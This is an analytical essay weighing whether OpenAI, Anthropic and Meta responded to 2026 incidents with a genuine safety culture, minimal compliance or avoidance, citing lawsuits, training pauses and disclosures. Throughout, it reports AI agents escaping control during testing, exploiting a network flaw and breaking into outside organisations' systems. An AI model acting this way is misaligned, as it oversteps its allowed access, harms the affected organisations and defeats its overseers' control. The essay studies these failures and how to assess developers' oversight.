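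Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attack caught OpenAI's officials unaware. This suggests incompetence, which fits none of the three types. More seriously, California accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI would fit the avoidance type if it ignored the signs, but not if it missed them through incompetence. No court has tested the allegation. Records of what managers knew before July, and when they gave those assurances, could settle the question.

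The September pause is better evidence for OpenAI, because its own monitors detected the problem and it stopped more than the faulty training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes an 11-day halt after the model exploited a flaw in the network configuration. A company with a genuine safety culture could respond this way to a small warning, but so could a minimal compliance company while politicians, journalists and state investigators were watching. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* describes that scrutiny and OpenAI's expectation that it would need to pause again. A similar pause after a fault that nobody outside knew about would be stronger evidence of a genuine safety culture. Computing records would also show whether the work had stopped. If managers had secretly continued it, the announcement would point to avoidance.

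OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra has similar explanations. The company may have given up revenue to protect the public, or applied a safety standard that customers and regulators would have insisted on anyway. It may also have given up less than the announcement suggests, because EconoTimes was already reporting on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November. An assessor would want to know which standard the earlier model failed and whether the successor had to meet the same one. If OpenAI lowered the standard for the successor without saying so, its conduct could be classed as avoidance.

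Anthropic's delay could be the best example of early action here, or it could have nothing to do with safety. The company has said no incident prompted the delay. If managers wanted time to investigate a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone, the delay is evidence of a genuine safety culture. If they agreed to it because regulators or customers demanded it, it is evidence of minimal compliance, and if they were waiting for computer chips, it is evidence of neither. An outside auditor could learn the reason from the internal decision paper, if Anthropic allowed access to it.

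### Incidents, disclosure and people who speak up

KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic's disclosure concerned three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. A genuine safety culture would fit if the developers searched for the incidents and reported them because the people affected needed to know. Minimal compliance would fit if they disclosed only what the law would soon have required or what an affected company was about to make public. Avoidance would fit if managers had known for some time and kept quiet while the affected companies remained at risk.

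To choose between these readings, it would help to know when the developer first had evidence of each incident, when it told the affected company, and when it told the public. A short delay can be legitimate because an early announcement could reveal a weakness that others might exploit, but a long delay in telling the affected company is harder to defend.

OpenAI has published much more about its conduct, but the evidence is also more contested. It released its account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to a separate investigation by METR. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour by its models had driven it. This move to a broader and less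 comfortable explanation is what one would expect from a company that looks for causes.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. It says the state is singling it out over a problem every major developer has found.

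These accounts can both be accurate. A company may publish a great deal about one famous incident and little about dozens of others. Its lawyers may also limit what it tells an investigator even if it has nothing discreditable to hide, so sparse answers to a subpoena are weaker evidence than a falsified log. Avoidance fits if managers withheld incidents that left other organisations exposed, while minimal compliance fits if OpenAI disclosed what it had to and left out only minor events. A complete list of the incidents would make the choice easier, particularly its entries on any involving foreign government databases with sensitive health information. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions such incidents among the state's allegations.

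California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further and blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is a party to the case, so an assessor should treat this as an accusation. An assessor should be similarly cautious about OpenAI's assurances, such as the statement by its head of research, Mia Glaese, in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* that the company was committed to higher standards even when they slowed development.

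OpenAI's employees can now flag incidents for possible publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The most informative test, though, is how managers responded to the researchers who thought better monitoring was important before the attack. If the researchers raised the matter and managers answered them seriously but made a poor decision, the company looks incompetent on this point. If managers filed the concerns and waited for a rule or an accident, the company fits minimal compliance. If managers silenced the researchers, it fits avoidance. Interviewing those researchers without their managers present would be a good place to start.
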